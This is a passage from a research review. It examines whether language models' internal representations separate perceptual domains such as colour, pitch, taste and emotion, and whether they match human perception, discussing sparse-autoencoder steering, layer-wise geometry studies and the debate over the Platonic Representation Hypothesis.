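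Steering raised the target value, but it often changed unrelated concepts as well. Mueller and colleagues measure this with two ratios. Selectivity is the change in the target value when one feature is steered, divided by the total change in all values of the other concepts. Independence is the change in a value when its own feature is steered, divided by the total change in that value when the features for other concepts are steered. Higher is better for both, and neither has an upper limit. The table gives the averages when two labels in the training data had a correlation of 0.1.

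| Type of autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard type) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Top-K (keeps a fixed number of active features) | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. This total covers seven to nine other values, so the average unintended change is roughly half as large as the intended one. The total counts some changes twice, because a shift towards the past tense is also a shift away from the present. Even so, these features are far from controlling one concept each. A few were much more selective than average, reaching as high as 1.01 in the same conditions. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 made some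 autoencoders more selective and others less.

Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about children and a box of pencils. With the feature for science turned up, it wrote about a girl with "a rare genetic disorder". When the autoencoder's training data had always paired science with positive sentiment, turning up the science feature produced a story about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition, so the feature seems to have added some positive sentiment too.

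When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the change was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each alone (R² of 0.98 or higher). They call such features disjoint. Interference between features therefore doesn't explain their lack of selectivity. Disjoint features can still each change more than one concept. For example, if one feature raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, and another raises "science" by 1 and "positive" by 2, steering both raises each concept by 3, exactly the sum.

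A likely reason for the gap is that a sparse autoencoder's objective covers only one layer and, as Dhor and Chen point out, leaves out the layers that produced the activations and those that will use them. Training can therefore find directions that a program reads separately, but the objective doesn't reward finding directions that later layers use separately. Consistent with this, Dana Arad and colleagues had earlier found that the features that best detect a concept in the input were almost never the ones that best control it in the output. However, in tests by Mueller and colleagues, choosing features by their estimated effect on the output made steering stronger but slightly less selective.

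Steering at five times the highest normal activation is a very large intervention, and its size may have caused some of the side effects. The sentences are simple, and Mueller and colleagues studied only four concepts, each with a few fixed values. They also steered single features, so the results do not show that whole subspaces would be equally unselective. In RAVEL, subspaces trained to leave other attributes unchanged affected them much less than autoencoder features did.

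Grouping properties by their subspaces alone can give the wrong quality domains. Two domains could have perpendicular subspaces and still affect each other in later layers, as sentiment and subject matter did here. Hue and saturation could have separate directions that later layers always combine, as in the account of colour perception by Edmunds and colleagues. A direct test would change a model's representation of an object's hue and measure whether its saturation, shape and weight change too. RAVEL comes closest, with colour, size and texture as attributes of objects, but it treats colour as a single attribute, so it cannot show how a model organises the dimensions within colour.

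## Does the geometry inside language models match human perception, and why would it?

Even if a language model keeps colour in its own subspace, it could arrange the colours there differently from how people perceive them. Researchers can test this by comparing the distances between the model's activations for different colours with human judgements of how similar those colours are.

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only language models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a standard colour space in which distance approximates the difference people see. The two arrangements were similar, and the match was closer in larger models. In 2023 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked language models to judge the similarity of pairs of stimuli in six sensory modalities. The answers recovered the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together.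 However, a model trained on many descriptions of the colour wheel could give good answers regardless of the geometry of its activations.

### Four domains, layer by layer

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, examined the activations themselves. They tested colour, pitch, taste and emotion in four small open models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. The procedure was the same for each domain:

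1. Put each stimulus into a short fixed prompt, such as "The description of color given as #9B081A", where the code specifies amounts of red, green and blue light. Pitches appeared as frequencies in hertz, tastes as names of substances such as quinine, and emotions as words such as "afraid".
2. Record the activation of the last token at every layer.
3. Calculate the cosine distance between every pair of activations, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.
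4. Turn these distances into a two-dimensional map by multidimensional scaling, and do the same with the human data.
5. Compare the model with the human data at each layer, using two scores.

The first score, representational similarity analysis (RSA), is the rank correlation between the model's distances and the human ones, so it depends only on their order. If people rate the differences among three colours as 1, 2 and 3, and the model's distances are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, the correlation is perfect. The second score is the error that remains after Procrustes analysis rotates the model's map to fit the human map as closely as possible. It reflects the shape of the maps, but only in two dimensions.

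The human data for colour, pitch and taste came from older experiments that Marjieh and colleagues had compiled. For emotion, Singh and Chopra used people's ratings of words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance.

| Domain | Map at the best layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A circle like the colour wheel | The match weakens, though in Qwen it recovers briefly before falling again |
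| Pitch | A smooth arc from low to high | The arc gradually distorts |
| Emotion | Ordered by pleasantness and arousal | The match stays fairly stable |
| Taste | Primary tastes and mixtures in roughly the human order | The match falls quickly and unevenly |

Singh and Chopra plot the scores as a curve for each model and mainly compare the curves' shapes. The match was generally weak in the first layers, strongest at an intermediate layer, and weaker towards the end. It peaked earliest for taste, followed by pitch, colour and emotion. They conclude that a model forms perceptual geometry temporarily, on the way to predicting the next token.

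Taste had high Procrustes scores but lower rank correlations than the other domains, so the models had the overall layout roughly right but many individual distances wrong. Two dimensions may be too few for taste. Gärdenfors describes an older proposal that tastes lie on the surface of a tetrahedron, with salty, sour, sweet and bitter at the corners. Four equidistant points can't fit on a flat map without distortion. If taste has this shape, the human and model maps both lose information, and a good fit between them is weaker evidence that the models match human perception. Gärdenfors wrote in 2004 that the best model of taste space was still unsettled, so the human baseline may account for part of the mismatch.

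### How much geometry do the prompts supply?

Colour codes with similar amounts of red, green and blue usually stand for similar colours. A model that represented only those three amounts would therefore partly match the human data without having learned anything about how colours look.

A match with human pitch may also reflect only the order of the numbers, because any model that represents numbers in order could produce an arc from frequencies in hertz. People hear notes an octave apart as similar, so in a human-like geometry middle C (262 Hz) should lie closer to the next C (523 Hz) than to the F sharp between them (370 Hz). The arc that Singh and Chopra describe runs from low to high and doesn't require octaves to be close. A useful control would be to put the same numbers into prompts about weight and check whether the match with human pitch disappears.

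Choosing the best-scoring layer can also exaggerate the match. With about 30 layers to choose from, the best score will be higher than a typical one even if the model's distances are unrelated to human judgements. Singh and Chopra resampled the stimuli 1,000 times to check whether the results depended on a few of them, but this does not correct for choosing the best layer.

A more basic limit is that these comparisons used stimuli already sorted by domain, colours only with colours and pitches only with pitches, and whole activations rather than a subspace. A model that used the same directions for hue and pitch could still match people in both domains. The results therefore concern similarity within a domain and do not show that the model separates that domain from others.

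To test whether a model separates domains, researchers would need stimuli that vary in two domains at once, such as objects of different colours and weights. They could then check whether distances combine as they do for people, by the Euclidean rule within colour and the city-block rule between colour and weight. Repeating the experiment on much larger models would also be worthwhile, since Abdou and colleagues found that the match improved as models grew.

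### A weaker match for colour names

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) uses people's descriptions of colours. One dataset has 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green". Another has 21,364 more fanciful ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night".

They averaged the activations over each description and compared the result with CIELAB using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA turns each set of distances into a table of similarities and measures how well the two tables agree, where 1 is a perfect match. For samples of 122 plain English descriptions, five text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 at their best layers and between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last layer.

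The scores depended heavily on whether a description contained a basic colour term (a common word such as "green"). The table gives CKA scores for the full set of plain English descriptions.

| Model | With a basic term: best layer | Last layer | Without: best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
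| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Loyola and colleagues also compared how a model arranges the same colours in different languages. The arrangements agreed much better with one another than with CIELAB, with average scores between languages of 0.56 to 0.71 before the first layer and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last. They conclude that the models learn a geometry that reflects how languages name colours and only weakly reflects how people see them.

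Shared words probably explain some of the early match. For descriptions with a basic colour term, three of the four models in the table did best at layer 0, before any processing, where a description is the average of fixed vectors for its tokens. "Dark green" and "light green" are close together there because both contain "green". If so, the later fall is partly the loss of this overlap in wording rather than of a colour space the model had computed, and the evidence for perceptual geometry is even weaker than the scores suggest.

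A model can contain the information needed to classify colours even if the distances between colours in its activations only weakly match human perception. For example, a linear classifier could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy from the activations of Mistral's layer 6.

Loyola and colleagues attribute the weaker match in later layers to the training goal, since predicting the next token rewards choosing the right word rather than preserving how similar two colours look. As support, they found a better match in layers where activations spread over many directions than in layers where they were concentrated in a few. The input also matters, as Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* that models trained on pictures as well as text acquire a human-like geometry.

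### Distance along a curve

Studies may disagree partly because they measure distance differently. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, much as Gärdenfors treats a dimension. For example, hues lie on a circle, with distance measured around it, and years lie on a line.

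Researchers collected English colour names from an online survey and ran them through an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of 3,072 numbers. Reduced to three dimensions, the names formed a bent loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow and orange. The researchers had removed pale and very bright colours, as well as names taken from fruits and gemstones, so the loop is evidence only about hue.

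Their main theorem explains how such a bent loop could still preserve the right distances. It assumes that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance d between them, roughly as

cosine similarity ≈ 1 − a·d²

for some positive constant a. All representations have length 1, so the straight-line distance between two of them is √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity), or about √(2a)·d. Every small step in the feature becomes a step √(2a) times as long in the model, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for a whole path. If a = 0.08, the ratio is 0.4, and a path of length 5 in the feature has length 2 in the model.

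The ratio holds only along the curve. If the curve bends, two distant hues may be much closer in a straight line than along it. Singh and Chopra compared cosine distances between all pairs, so they may have underestimated how well the models preserve human distances. But the theorem doesn't specify which distances a model will learn. Any feature that meets the assumption would keep its own geometry, whether or not that geometry matches human perception.

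### Circles from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation of where these shapes come from. They start with word embeddings, which simple programs learn from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The relevant quantity is approximately the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

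PMI = log [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

Karkada and colleagues studied a measure of word co-occurrence that is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. They found that for the months of the year, its value depends mainly on the interval between the two months, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. They call this property translation symmetry and prove that it makes the months' representations form a circle.

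A made-up example with six hue words shows why. Suppose the value is 1 for a word with itself, 0.6 for neighbours on the colour wheel, 0.2 for words two steps apart and 0 for opposites. Every row of the table then contains the same numbers, shifted by one place:

| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Orange | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
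| Yellow | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

(The other three rows continue the pattern.) The principal components of any such table are waves around the circle. The slowest wave is a cosine and sine pair, each with a variance of 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. The three faster waves each have a variance of 0.2. Plotting the first two components therefore puts the six words at equal angles around a circle, and these components account for 82% of the variation among the words. The faster waves bend the circle into further dimensions, as in the loops that Modell and colleagues found.

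The same reasoning predicts an open curve for years and a bent sheet for places on a map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

The circle of months remained even when data was removed on how often months occur with one another, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the words that months share keep them in order. Words for numbers, which have no season, could not restore the circle.

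Karkada and colleagues did not test colour, which may fit the theory less well than months do. "Red" and "blue" often appear together in descriptions of flags and sports teams, although they are not neighbours on the colour wheel. Shared objects could correct for this, as seasonal words do for months, but writers rarely mention a colour that readers already expect. For example, Kumar and colleagues cite the finding that "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana".

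A circle of hues in a language model is weak evidence of anything specifically perceptual, because months also form a circle and nobody perceives months through a sense. Karkada and colleagues describe such circles as "a form of perceptual grounding", while Loyola and colleagues deny that colour geometry is strongly grounded. They disagree partly about what counts as grounding, since a model can put the hues in the right order without matching the distances between them in CIELAB.

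### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

A broader explanation is that text and pictures describe the same world, so good models of either should come to represent it in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes this, and takes its name from Plato's view that appearances are shadows of a deeper reality.

The mathematical argument assumes that the world is a series of events, each corresponding to exactly one text and exactly one picture. Any two events then occur together equally often in text and in pictures. A learner that makes similarity equal to PMI, up to a constant, will therefore arrive at the same similarities from either source.

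Huh and colleagues tested this on colour. They calculated how often colours occur near one another in a collection of small photographs, and the resulting arrangement of colours resembled both CIELAB and the one in language models. The photographs already reflect human vision, so this is weaker support than it looks. Cameras record three colour channels because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, not because light has three components. Models that converged on the physical world alone might not have a human colour domain.

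Real text also breaks the one-to-one assumption, because a caption leaves out most of what its picture contains. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions improved the match between language and vision models.

Their main evidence comes from nearest neighbours. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then counted how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item, that means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance among 1,024 items.

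### Criticism of the convergence claim

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Similarity scores such as CKA rise with the number of dimensions, even for random data. Studies also often report the best match over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score well.

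To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and recalculated the best score 200 times. The corrected score counts only the part of the real score above a threshold that nearly all the shuffled scores fall below. If the real score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17.

The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models.

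| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (all similarities) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Models increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. Shared neighbourhoods could put orange between red and yellow in every model without fixing the distances between them, so they would not determine whether the region for "red" is convex.

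Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a maximum taken over layers can remove a real trend, so convergence on overall geometry remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, since some compare which items are neighbours and others compare the sizes of distances.

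*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data rather than a common model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that agreement between models does not establish what their representations are about, and may partly reflect chance correlations. Even *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, says there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

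This last question matters most for human domains. Two models could agree perfectly because both learned from the same web pages, and still differ from people.

### Factors in the monkey brain

Neural networks can also be compared with brains without using text. In 2021 Irina Higgins and colleagues compared the latent variables of β-VAEs trained on pictures of faces with recordings from face areas in macaque brains. They found that single latent variables often resembled single neurons, and did so more closely than those of the other models they tested. This suggests that the brain may separate some of the same factors as a disentangling network.

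It is harder to say why. If β-VAE's axes come from the noise in its encoder, as Rolínek and colleagues argued, brains would need a bias with a similar effect. The result also concerns faces and a network trained on pictures, so it doesn't explain how a language model could acquire a colour domain. A neuron that follows one factor is not evidence of how the animal judges similarity. Still, macaques don't learn words, so if their neurons separate these factors, language cannot be the only source of such dimensions.

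### Concepts that people can share

Freyd suggested that dimensions become neat because people have to share knowledge. If so, we have a reason to expect human domains in text in particular. Someone who has never seen maroon can learn roughly what it looks like from "a dark red with some brown", as long as speaker and listener use the same few dimensions. Over time, a community would tend to keep concepts that people can pass on this way.

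If Freyd is right, language models learn from relevant evidence, since text consists of what people have managed to share. The match with human perception should then be closest where the vocabulary is most widely shared. The higher scores for basic colour terms fit this prediction, although repeated words may account for part of the difference. The emotion results fit too, but the human data were ratings of words, so the models and the human baseline both depend on vocabulary.

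The argument also limits what a match can prove about perception. Models and people might agree because both have learned the same system of words, even if people's senses make many further distinctions. Researchers could test this with qualities that people can tell apart but rarely name, such as different shades of green. If text mainly preserves what people need to share, models should match human judgements much better for colours with different names than for shades with the same name.
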